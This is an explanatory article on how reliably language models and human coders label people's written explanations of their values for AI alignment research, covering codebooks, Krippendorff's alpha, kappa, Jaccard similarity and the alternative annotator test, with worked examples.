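# How reliably can language models code people's explanations of their values for AI alignment research?

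## What is a value rationale, and what does coding one involve?

A value rationale is a free-text statement in which a person says what they value or why they made a value judgement. For example, someone might pick one chatbot answer over another and add "this one didn't lecture me", or a survey respondent might write three sentences on how an AI ought to behave. Such statements give AI alignment researchers some of their evidence about what people value. These researchers try to make AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act in line with human preferences and values.

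To find patterns in thousands of such statements, researchers code them by assigning each text one or more category labels, such as "truthfulness", and counting the labels. Human readers used to do nearly all of this work, but researchers now often give it to a language model, called a model coder. How well a model can code depends on the task, which involves more judgement than simply attaching labels.

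### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Most alignment training runs on thinner data than this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, outline it, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a preference model on those comparisons, and the preference model's scores then serve as the reward when developers train the language model further. A common version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a score s and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

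P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))).

If the two scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. A newer method, direct preference optimization, has no separate preference model but still needs the comparisons, as Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They read 94 alignment papers and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values and never define values.

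The formula does not include people's reasons for their choices. Suppose two people both prefer answer A, one because it cites sources and the other because it is short. Their data are identical, yet they would disagree about a long answer full of citations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a pairwise choice leaves out how strong the preference is, whether the person was thinking of their own taste or of the public good, and anything they wanted that neither answer offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give an example of that last problem. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but if every candidate reply is secular, their choices cannot reveal this, though a written comment could.

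Ratings help measure how strongly people hold a preference. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants scored each chatbot answer from 1 to 100 and also scored how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and safety. The researchers chose those attributes, whereas a value rationale lets the person choose the topic, and this seems to matter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM and found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback did give length less weight when they rated answers. Their relative priorities among the surveyed attributes did not predict this. The comparison is a little unfair because the survey never asked about length, but writing freely lets people raise topics that a survey leaves out.

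A rationale is a self-report, and people can be wrong about themselves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their judgements with plausible theories about what should have influenced them. Similarly, Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values is discussed below, writes that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously (Schwartz, 2022). Chen and colleagues found that the reasons endorsed on rating scales in PRISM followed how participants perceived an answer more closely than they followed its measurable features. So a coder who labels a rationale "truthfulness" has recorded that the person saw or wanted truthfulness, but has not established that truthfulness drove the choice.

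Explanations written by a model are a different kind of text from those written by people. *From Weights to Words* (2026) prompted a model to imagine a large, diverse group of people and list reasons someone might choose one option over another. *PALMs* (2026) used a model to generate rationales for chosen and rejected answers, some framed around human values, and then had two annotators rate how well each rationale invoked its assigned concept and fitted a persona. That check is reasonable for its purpose, but it can't establish that any actual person held the reason. Text generated to express a named value is probably also easier to code than something a person typed in a hurry.

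### From texts to codes

A code is a category label that a coder assigns to a text. A codebook is the list of codes with their definitions and the rules for applying them, usually with examples. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order of work. Researchers write the codebook and draw a sample of texts, ideally at random. Two or more people code the whole sample, and the team measures how often they agree. If agreement is high enough, the team begins coding the larger collection.

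This is deductive coding, which means applying an existing codebook to texts. In inductive coding, researchers develop the codes from the texts themselves. *Development of ARCADIA*, a paper about a tool for assessing peer-review reports in biomedicine, coded open-ended survey answers inductively. Two investigators independently drafted codes from the first 100 participants' answers, agreed on a codebook with a third colleague, and applied it to the remaining answers, adding codes when an answer raised something new. As this example suggests, researchers often combine the two approaches. Deductive coding makes studies easier to compare, while inductive coding can identify values that an existing codebook leaves out.

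Before anyone assigns a code, the team has to decide how much text each code applies to, such as a whole survey answer, a sentence or a clause. Chen and colleagues applied automatic rules clause by clause, to keep a request for brevity separate from a request for more detail in the same comment. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, used a unit made up of a conclusion, a premise, and whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. One of their arguments opposes ending economic sanctions because sanctions provide security and ensure fair treatment, and it carries codes for societal security and for concern with equality and justice. Without the conclusion, a reader would not know what the premise was meant to support or oppose. Similarly, a value rationale such as "This one was more honest" is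 hard to interpret without seeing the two answers.

The next decision is whether a text gets one code or several. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an interview study of Claude users, assigned each person a single main category for what they wanted from AI but allowed several for what worried them. A coder who can assign only one label has to rank whatever is in the text. Allowing several labels avoids this but requires many more decisions, because each code becomes its own yes-or-no question. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of reactions to AI answers on political issues, the prompt tells the model to decide, for every reason on a list, whether the user's comment includes it. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) describes annotators who had to choose between one and five values per argument. Requiring at least one value makes coders assign one even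 to a text that expresses none. Some researchers use degrees instead of yes-or-no labels. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), a study of AI-generated debates, a model scores each value from 0 to 1.

People also mention values to reject them. "I don't want it to act like my friend" is about friendship, but a simple count of mentions would group it with requests for a friendly AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who coded PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave, therefore used 1 for a value the person wants, −1 for one whose opposite they want, 0 for a mixed or unclear mention, and N/A for a value that does not come up. The codes 0 and N/A are easy to confuse. One prompt in their appendix includes a rule to use N/A for absent values and another to use 0 when a value "is not mentioned/implied". A model that followed the second rule would code absent values as if they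 were mixed or unclear mentions.

Then the coders work separately, because if one can see the other's labels, their agreement may just be copying. Afterwards they compare results, discuss the disagreements and revise the codebook where its wording caused them. Chew and colleagues note that teams often settle such disputes in conversation and never write the decision down. Coders who took part will remember it, but a model has only the prompt, so unwritten rules that cause no trouble within a team can lead to errors when a model does the coding.

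Researchers use language models to code rationales because of the volume of text. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people in 70 languages in one week. Zhang and colleagues released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, and 44% of its annotations include a written explanation, or roughly 100,000 texts. At one minute each, one person would need about 1,700 hours to code them once.

### Schwartz's theory and the codebooks built on it

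Coding values deductively requires a list of values, and very often that list is based on Schwartz's work. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) define basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. The original 1992 theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

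These values are arranged in a circle, where neighboring values have similar motivations and opposite values tend to conflict. Defying authority, for instance, fits with both self-direction and stimulation but clashes with conformity. Schwartz's overview, *Basic Human Values*, summarizes the circle with two dimensions: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus concern for others. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. The 2012 revision divided the circle into 19 narrower values, and data from 6,059 people in ten countries largely supported the predicted order.

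The theory gives coders a broad set of values that has been used across cultures, but it does not draw sharp lines between them. Schwartz compared the circle to the continuum of colours and called his own division of it arbitrary, and according to the 2012 paper, the ten values have fuzzy boundaries. Two careful coders can therefore assign the same sentence to different neighbouring values. Common practice in automatic value detection makes this worse. According to *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), such systems typically predict values as independent labels or arrange them in a fixed hierarchy. With independent labels and exact matching, mistaking self-direction for its neighbour stimulation is penalised as heavily as mistaking it for conformity.

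Researchers also adapt the theory to suit the texts they code. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues use 54 values grouped into 20 categories. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale started from ValueCompass, a framework that draws on Schwartz, and added codes for an AI that imitates humans and for one that seeks a relationship with the user. They made a bigger change because Schwartz's values are goals for a person's own life, whereas people describing their ideal AI are talking about how a machine should behave. Their definitions therefore describe the machine, as in the code for an AI that is "content with what it has", and this can reverse the meaning of a familiar word.

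### Coding one short rationale

Take an invented rationale: "Give me the facts and let me decide." Here are four codes that a coder might consider for it.

| Code | Definition | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) | The AI relies on accurate, verifiable facts | 1 |
| Influential (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) | The AI takes a position and tries to influence users, as against staying neutral | −1 |
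| Autonomy (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) | The AI operates without human control | N/A, or perhaps −1 |
| Self-direction–action (Schwartz and colleagues) | Freedom to determine one's own actions | Present |

"Give me the facts" is the easier half of the rationale to code, but the codebook has both a "truthful" code and a separate code for honesty, defined as being truthful in words and actions. Without a rule for telling the two apart, one coder will assign only "truthful" while another assigns both.

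"Let me decide" is harder to code because the person never mentions persuasion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted similar wishes, such as "leave the decision to the human", as opposition to being influenced, which seems fair. But their prompt also forbids inferring values without explicit evidence, so a strict coder could enter N/A. The codebook needs to specify how explicit a statement must be, preferably with an example close to this one.

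This codebook's autonomy code is easy to misapply here because it concerns the AI's autonomy, while the rationale is about the user's. A coder who goes by the label and enters 1 records a person who wants to make their own decisions as someone who wants an AI free of human control. Under Schwartz's refined list, the same words would correctly count as a positive mention of self-direction.

If the study allows only one label, the coder must also choose between the part of the sentence about facts and the part about deciding. Teams reading the same sentence could therefore report different findings, either that people want truthful AI or that they want to keep control of their choices.

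## What does Krippendorff's alpha measure, and how is a model compared with human coders?

Careful coders can read the same sentence differently, so researchers check how often their coders agree before trusting the codes. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two coders gave the same label. It is easy to compute but can be very misleading. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures by Artstein and Poesio, discusses a case where 95% of items belong to one of two categories. Two coders who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

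Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed a coefficient that corrects for this. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement coders actually show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha is 1 when the coders never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they disagree more often than that.

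### Building alpha from paired labels

Suppose two coders read 100 rationales and decide whether the code "truthfulness" applies to each. Each coder applies it to 10 rationales, but only 5 are the same. They therefore disagree on 10 rationales and agree that the code is absent from 85.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, enters each text in a table twice, once in each order, because it doesn't matter which coder gave which label. The 100 texts give 200 entries:

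| | Paired with "absent" | Paired with "present" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Present | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Twenty of the 200 entries are mismatches, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all 200 differ, which is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.181, or about 0.45.

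In a second example, the code is more common. Each coder assigns it to 50 texts, and they share 45 of these, so they again disagree on 10. The bag now holds 100 labels of each kind, two random draws differ with probability 0.503, and alpha is about 0.80. Percent agreement is 90% in both cases.

The difference comes from the texts where the code is absent. With the rare code, most of the 90% agreement comes from rationales that plainly have nothing to do with truthfulness. The two coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 texts where at least one of them applied the code. With the common code, they agreed on 45 of 55 such texts.

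Some methodologists consider it a flaw that alpha can be low even when coders agree on most texts. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) lists this combination as one of two "paradoxes" of Cohen's kappa, a close relative of alpha, and other researchers prefer coefficients that fall less when a code is rare. But if the aim is to find out whether coders can recognise a rare value, a low alpha is a fair warning that they may not. However, alphas for codes with different prevalence can't be compared as measures of the coders' skill. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), which recoded texts from 14 political science studies, attributes some of its low alphas partly to rare codes. Papers should therefore report prevalence next to alpha, and preferably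 the whole table.

### The thresholds of 0.80 and 0.667

Researchers usually cite Krippendorff for two cut-offs. They treat codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and draw only tentative conclusions from codes with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* traces the 0.8 figure to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. His remark was about how one field used its codes at the time, and it applied only if coders' errors were random. Computational linguists later adopted the number for other coefficients and purposes.

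Reidsma and Carletta used simulated data to test whether 0.8 is a safe cut-off for reliability. They generated items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate coders' mistakes, and trained a neural network on them. When the mistakes were random, the network could learn the real pattern even from labels with low reliability. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned the overuse too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. If the real pattern was weak, this happened even with a reliability above 0.8. A single cut-off can't rule out such errors because two datasets with the same coefficient can contain very different kinds of disagreement.

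On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, which González-Prieto and colleagues reproduce, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement. A coefficient of 0.65 is therefore substantial on that scale, but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

A sensible minimum for alpha depends on the claim. If a study finds that 60% of people mention truthfulness and 10% mention tradition, a fair amount of random error won't reverse the order, but comparing 12% with 10% requires much more reliable codes. Showing that alpha is significantly above zero is not enough for either comparison. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) call that test irrelevant because users of the data need to know how far the codes fall short of perfect reliability.

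### Missing labels and degrees of disagreement

Alpha can be calculated even if some coders don't label every text. When several coders label a text, every pair of their labels enters the table, weighted so that each label counts once. A text with only one label is left out because that label can't be paired. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four coders label 12 items and leave 7 of the 48 cells blank. One of the 41 labels has no other label to pair with, and the remaining 40 give an alpha of 0.74.

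This helps when a large team divides up the reading, but a blank has to mean that nobody made a judgement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's N/A code, for instance, is itself a judgement. If a team entered it as missing data, alpha would cover only the texts where at least two coders thought the value came up, and would ignore every disagreement about whether it came up. A model's unusable answers raise a similar problem. If a model tends to fail on long or confusing rationales and the researchers leave those cells blank, they will measure its agreement on the easier texts.

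Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. The nominal version counts all mismatches equally, whereas the interval version squares the difference between the codes. On Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's scale, the interval version would count confusing a wanted value (1) with an unwanted one (−1) four times as heavily as confusing it with a mixed mention (0). The choice of version changes the result. Krippendorff's 12-item example gives 0.74 as nominal data and 0.85 as interval data. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated the tone of news articles on a four-step scale, and alpha is 0.48 if the steps are treated as unordered categories and 0.76 if they are treated as ranks.

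Krippendorff's guide includes a version of alpha for circular scales, which seems to suit Schwartz's circle of values. If a team spaced the ten values evenly around the circle, mistaking one value for its neighbour would count about a tenth as much as mistaking it for its opposite. Confusing self-direction with stimulation would therefore lower alpha much less. However, the team would have to defend the assumption of even spacing, and the alpha would no longer be comparable with one that counts every confusion equally. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted coefficients for many tasks but concede that the resulting scores are harder to interpret.

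### Several codes per text

Krippendorff's basic procedure evaluates one variable at a time. When coders can assign several codes to a rationale, reporting a separate alpha for each code's yes-or-no decisions is most informative. A codebook of 20 values then yields 20 alphas, and their average can hide a code that nobody applies consistently.

Computing a single alpha from the pooled yes-or-no decisions for all codes can give a positive value even when coders agree no more than chance on each code. Suppose two coders each assign one code to a random half of the texts and another to a random 2%. Alpha is about 0 for each code alone, but about 0.30 for the pooled decisions, only because both coders use the first code often and the second rarely.

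A third option treats the whole set of codes on a text as one label and measures how far apart two sets are. *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistical language R, lets users supply their own distance function, so a coder who assigns "truthful" and "honest" can count as partly agreeing with one who assigns only "truthful". The resulting alpha is a good summary of how coders handle the codebook overall, but it doesn't show which codes they disagree on.

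### Uncertainty for rare codes

An alpha calculated from a sample of texts is an estimate, and for rare codes it can be a very poor one. Suppose two coders read 100 rationales and each assigns a code to 2 of them, but only 1 rationale receives the code from both. Alpha is 0.49. If one coder removes the code from that rationale, alpha falls to −0.01, so changing a single label takes the result from moderate agreement to none beyond chance.

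Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the coded data many times and computing alpha each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In their news example, alpha is 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The bootstrap also gives the probability that the true alpha lies below a chosen minimum. In the example, this probability is 95% for a minimum of 0.80 and about 1% for 0.70. Their method resamples pairs of labels, but pairs from the same text are not independent, so resampling whole texts is probably safer.

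For the two cases of 100 rationales above, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval for alpha of roughly 0.16 to 0.73 for the rare code and 0.68 to 0.92 for the common one. The coders would have to read about 600 texts to estimate alpha as precisely for the rare code as for the common one. A team could save effort by picking texts that probably contain the code, but this makes the code more common in the sample, which changes alpha. The result would not describe the full collection unless the team corrected for the selection.

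### Reading alpha beside kappa and Jaccard similarity

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders with a slightly different model of chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Alpha's expected disagreement is based on everyone's labels pooled together, whereas kappa's expected agreement is based on how often each coder uses each code. If one coder assigns a code to 10% of texts and the other assigns it to 30%, kappa's expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 66%.

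Kappa and alpha are nearly identical when two coders use a code equally often, but kappa is higher when they don't. In an example from González-Prieto and colleagues, two researchers screen 15 papers, and one accepts 4 while the other accepts 9. They agree on 67% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.39 and an alpha of 0.34. Hayes and Krippendorff object to this property of kappa because a systematic difference between coders is a form of unreliability and should not improve their score. A model that assigns a code more often than the human coders do will therefore score slightly higher under kappa than under alpha.

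Jaccard similarity is the number of codes both coders assigned to a rationale, divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one coder assigns "truthful" and "self-direction" and the other assigns only "truthful", the similarity is 1/2. Researchers usually average this over all rationales. Codes that neither coder assigned don't count, so adding unused codes to the list doesn't raise the score. If neither coder assigns any codes, the formula gives 0/0, and researchers must either skip the rationale or score it as 1. Scoring these as 1 can raise the average a lot if many rationales have no codes from either coder.

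One can also compute the same ratio for one code across all texts. The table shows this ratio for the two cases above, along with F1. F1 is a common score in machine learning that combines the share of the reference coder's labels that the model found with the share of the model's labels that the reference coder also assigned.

| Measure | Rare code (10 texts each) | Common code (50 texts each) |
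|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The Jaccard similarity expected by chance depends on how common a code is. Two coders who assigned a code at random to 10% of texts would score about 0.05, while two who assigned one at random to half of the texts would score about 0.33. So a similarity of 0.33 is well above chance for the rare code but no better than chance for the common one. No general formula converts an average Jaccard similarity into an alpha. If one paper reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 and another reports an alpha of 0.5, a reader can't tell which coders agreed more without knowing how common the codes were.

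### Comparing a model with human coders

Many studies compare the model's codes with one consensus label per text, which the human coders reached by majority vote or discussion. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) computed alpha between each of 46 models and a single human gold standard for 150 synthetic interview transcripts about needs in refugee camps. Using a single standard makes it easy to rank models, but a consensus label doesn't show how much the coders disagreed before settling on it. The comparison also doesn't show how well an individual person would have scored.

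A model can seem better or worse than human coders depending on which agreement figures are compared. If three people and a model each pick the right yes-or-no label for 80% of texts, with independent errors, any two of the people agree on 68% of texts, and the model agrees with the people's majority vote on 74%. Comparing those two figures would make the model seem better than the people, although it is equally accurate. Each person agrees with the majority on 84% of texts because their own vote helped decide it, so comparing the model's 74% with that figure would make the model seem worse.

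The second approach measures the model's agreement with each human in turn and compares the average with the agreement between humans. Nakamura and colleagues did this with 13 models and three human coders. The humans worked only from the written codebook and could not discuss hard cases, so they had the same information as the models. That is fair to the models, but Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so the models probably had an easier benchmark to reach.

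Averaging a model's agreement with several human coders can also hide which coder it matches most closely. If each pair among three coders agrees at an alpha of 0.5, a model that copied the first coder exactly would have alphas of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 with the three. Its average of 0.67 would exceed the human benchmark of 0.5, even though it had only reproduced one person's coding. Reporting alpha for every pair separately would show this.

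Researchers can also add the model as one more coder and compute one alpha for the whole group. Suppose alpha is about 0.70 between any two humans and about 0.40 between the model and any human. With three humans, half of the pairs involve the model, and the pooled alpha is roughly 0.55. With ten humans, it rises to roughly 0.65, although the model is no better. A pooled alpha is therefore informative only when compared with the alpha for the humans alone, and even then a large human team dilutes the effect of the model's errors.

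### The alternative annotator test

None of these designs includes a rule for deciding whether the model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They recommend at least three human coders and 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts. The procedure is as follows.

1. Leave out one human. For each text, count how many of the remaining humans gave the same label as the model, and how many gave the same label as the person left out.
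2. Record which of the two matched the others at least as well. If they tie, both get the point. The model's share of points across all texts is its advantage probability, and the person left out has one too.
3. Test whether the model's advantage probability is significantly higher than the person's after subtracting a cost allowance, ε, from the person's. If it is, the model "wins" against that person.
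4. Put the person back, leave out the next one, and repeat until everyone has had a turn. Correct the results for the fact that several tests increase the risk of a false win.
5. Compute the winning rate, the share of humans against whom the model won. If it is at least 0.5, the model passes.

Leaving a person out of the consensus they are compared with removes the unfair advantage of having their own vote count towards it. The model and the person are then both compared with the same remaining coders.

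In an example round with 100 rationales, the model and the left-out person tie on 80, the person matches the other coders better on 12, and the model matches them better on 8. The model's advantage probability is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92, so the model does slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.15, the person's figure drops to 0.77 and the model wins, with a p-value of about 0.008, but with an allowance of 0.10, the p-value is about 0.09 and the model does not win.

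The allowance lets a model pass while doing somewhat worse than a person, which Calderon and colleagues justify by the money and labour the model saves. They suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, with smaller values when the humans agree poorly. When they varied the allowance, nearly all models failed on nearly every dataset at values below 0.05, and nearly all passed at values above 0.3. Between those values, the choice of allowance can decide whether a model passes, so researchers should set it before they see the results. The suggested values also make the test most lenient when the model is compared with experts, whose judgement is the most expensive. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to hire another expert, but the savings are not evidence that the model's codes are accurate.

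Ties create a more serious problem for value coding. Suppose three humans agree perfectly that a code applies to 5 of 100 rationales, and a model never assigns it. The model ties with each person on 95 texts and loses on 5. With an allowance of 0.15, it beats all three people and gets a winning rate of 1, although it has found none of the cases and its alpha with any of them is about 0. Calderon and colleagues recognise this flaw and offer a correction that gives more weight to texts whose majority label is rare. The 5 texts with the code then count as much in total as the other 95, the gap between the model and each person grows from 0.05 to 0.5, and the model fails. Studies that use the test for rare values therefore need the weighted version.

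Each code also needs its own test, because a single result for a whole questionnaire can hide failures on individual questions. Calderon and colleagues applied their test to six models and ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. One dataset contained ten questions about the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. All the models did well on the question about sensitivity, but all of them failed on four others.

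In many datasets, a large crowd of people each label a few texts, rather than a small team each labeling many. For these datasets, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces the leave-one-out rounds with repeated draws. For each text, the test draws three human labels, swaps one for the model's, and computes alpha with and without the swap. It repeats this on resampled texts, and the model passes if we can be 95% confident that the swap lowers alpha by no more than a small margin. Regardless of what the human labels cost, the default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha), so it is 0.02 if the human alpha is 0.80 and 0.05 if it is 0.50.

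Omar and colleagues tried this test in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 200 texts, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the humans passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 texts, 88% of the more accurate models passed. On 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model.

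The test's margin grows as human coders disagree more, so a model that answers at random can pass once the human alpha drops below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when the human alpha is below 0.2. This threshold is far lower than Krippendorff's 0.667 because it marks only the point at which comparing a model with people becomes meaningful. Codes at that level may still be too unreliable to support a finding.

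Both tests favor a model that matches the majority of coders. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gave the majority's answer would get the highest possible advantage probability. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of coders who read the same texts differently, and a model that matched the large group usually passed. If religious and secular coders, for instance, disagree about whether a rationale expresses tradition, a model could pass while consistently coding as the larger group does. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per text from every group.

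## How far do human coders agree about values?

People who code values by hand agree more often than chance would predict, but their agreement usually falls below even Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. Most of the evidence comes from arguments and tweets. These texts aren't value rationales about AI, but they are similarly short and were coded with similar codebooks.

### Agreement on arguments and tweets

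The argument data come from ValueEval, a 2023 competition in automatic value detection. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) describes the first part of the dataset, which contains 5,270 arguments. The labels came from 27 US-based crowdworkers selected after a short trial. Three workers read each argument and answered yes or no, for each of 54 values, to whether the arguer might cite that value if asked "Why is that good?" For example, the arguer might reply "Because it is good to be creative." The average alpha across the values was 0.49.

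Suppose coders apply one of these values to 10% of arguments, with an alpha of 0.49. When one coder assigns the value, the chance that a second coder also assigns it is 0.10 + 0.49 × 0.90, or about 54%, compared with 10% if they coded at random. So the coders are responding to something in the text, but one coder's label is a poor predictor of another's.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues later extended the dataset with the same procedure. Thirteen of the 27 crowdworkers returned and made 774,360 yes-or-no decisions about 4,780 new arguments. The researchers then rechecked 727 arguments by hand, partly because some coders were confused when an argument's premise and conclusion both mentioned a value.

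*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) presents 35,108 coded tweets on seven subjects, including Hurricane Sandy and the #MeToo movement. The codes came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs of a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Thirteen undergraduates went through repeated training sessions, and at least three of them coded each tweet for the ten virtues and vices, or as nonmoral.

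Hoover and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two coders. González-Prieto and colleagues explain that it pools everyone's labels as alpha does, and that the two are almost the same in a large sample. Across all the foundations, kappa ranged from 0.16 for tweets about All Lives Matter to 0.38 for tweets about Black Lives Matter. It varied much more for single codes, with 0.64 for loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets and −0.10 for authority in tweets collected for hate speech research.

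The paper gives a second coefficient, PABAK, which adjusts kappa for rare codes and is much higher. For a yes-or-no code, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus 1. In the hate-speech set, purity has a PABAK of 0.98 but a kappa of 0.10. A majority of coders saw purity in only 6 of the set's 4,961 tweets, so the 0.98 mostly reflects agreement that purity was absent. Hoover and colleagues still consider the adjusted agreement reasonably high.

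Gorter's bachelor's thesis, *Leveraging LLMs for subjective value detection in argument statements* (2024), reports a much smaller study with untrained coders. Five computer science students applied the same 54 values to 50 statements about a Dutch municipality's energy policy. Together they assigned an average of almost 11 different values to each statement. Fleiss' kappa was 0.01, but this figure is hard to interpret because the standard form of the statistic assumes one label per coder, and these coders could choose several.

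| Study | Texts | Coders | Codes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiesel and colleagues | 5,270 arguments | 27 selected crowdworkers, 3 per text | 54 values | Alpha 0.49 on average |
| Hoover and colleagues | 35,108 tweets | 13 trained undergraduates, at least 3 per text | 10 virtues and vices, plus nonmoral | Fleiss' kappa 0.16 to 0.38, depending on the subject |
| Gorter | 50 policy statements | 5 students, all reading every text | 54 values | Fleiss' kappa 0.01 |

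The table can't show that crowdworkers code better than trained students, because the two groups coded different material. Each argument came with a stated conclusion and a stance for or against it, while a tweet often has no context. Hoover and colleagues also chose most of their tweets because the wording suggested moral content, so their figures don't apply to tweets in general.

### Why values are harder to code than topics

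Coders can usually identify a comment about privacy from a word or phrase, but they often have to infer values that the text doesn't mention. One of Kiesel and colleagues' examples is the argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to commit it. The reader has to infer the value behind this argument, such as behaving properly or having a safe country.

Agreement seems to rise when the moral content is explicit. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, reports high kappas for about half of its topics and attributes them to how openly moral those topics are. The ValueEval results in *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, 2023) fit this pattern. The best system reached an F1 of 0.87 for concern with nature, but no system got above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. Hedonism and humility are also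 the rarest categories in the main data, which probably explains part of the gap. Explicitness may also contribute, because arguments about nature tend to mention forests or pollution, whereas people rarely say that they are appealing to humility.

Neighbouring values also overlap. One example in Hoover and colleagues' coding guide is a tweet that mentions prayer. It could be about purity, but if the person is praying for someone else's recovery, it could be about care, or both. Under the guide, coders may use both codes but should do so sparingly, so two people who understand the tweet in the same way may still label it differently.

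The same words can also express different values. The guide gives the example of someone writing that everything going on with abortion is "reprehensible". A secular liberal might mean that the state is violating women's rights, which would be a concern with fairness, while a conservative Christian might mean that abortion violates something sacred. A coder can't tell which is meant from the text alone. Value rationales have the same problem. For example, "this answer was fairer" could mean that the answer gave both sides equal space, or that it stood up for the weaker side.

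Coders therefore have to decide how much to infer. A strictly literal coder would find harm in a tweet threatening to "murder" a dog for being too cute, while one who infers freely will end up guessing about the author. Hoover and colleagues told their coders to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer intent only when they could strongly defend it. Kiesel and colleagues asked theirs whether a value *might* be the arguer's justification, which invites more inference. Neither rule is wrong, but coders on the same team will often disagree if half follow one and half follow the other.

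*That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of attitudes to "cancelling" people, reports agreement on two kinds of judgment within one annotation project. Average alpha was 0.50 for stance and 0.22 for acceptability. Judging acceptability probably depends more on the coder's own moral views than identifying a value in someone else's text does, so the gap may overstate how difficult value coding is.

### Broad and fine-grained categories

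Merging codes into broader categories removes some disagreements. If one coder assigns "have equality" and another assigns "be just", they disagree on two of the 54 values. Both values belong to the category "universalism: concern", so the coders agree when the researchers use the 20 categories instead.

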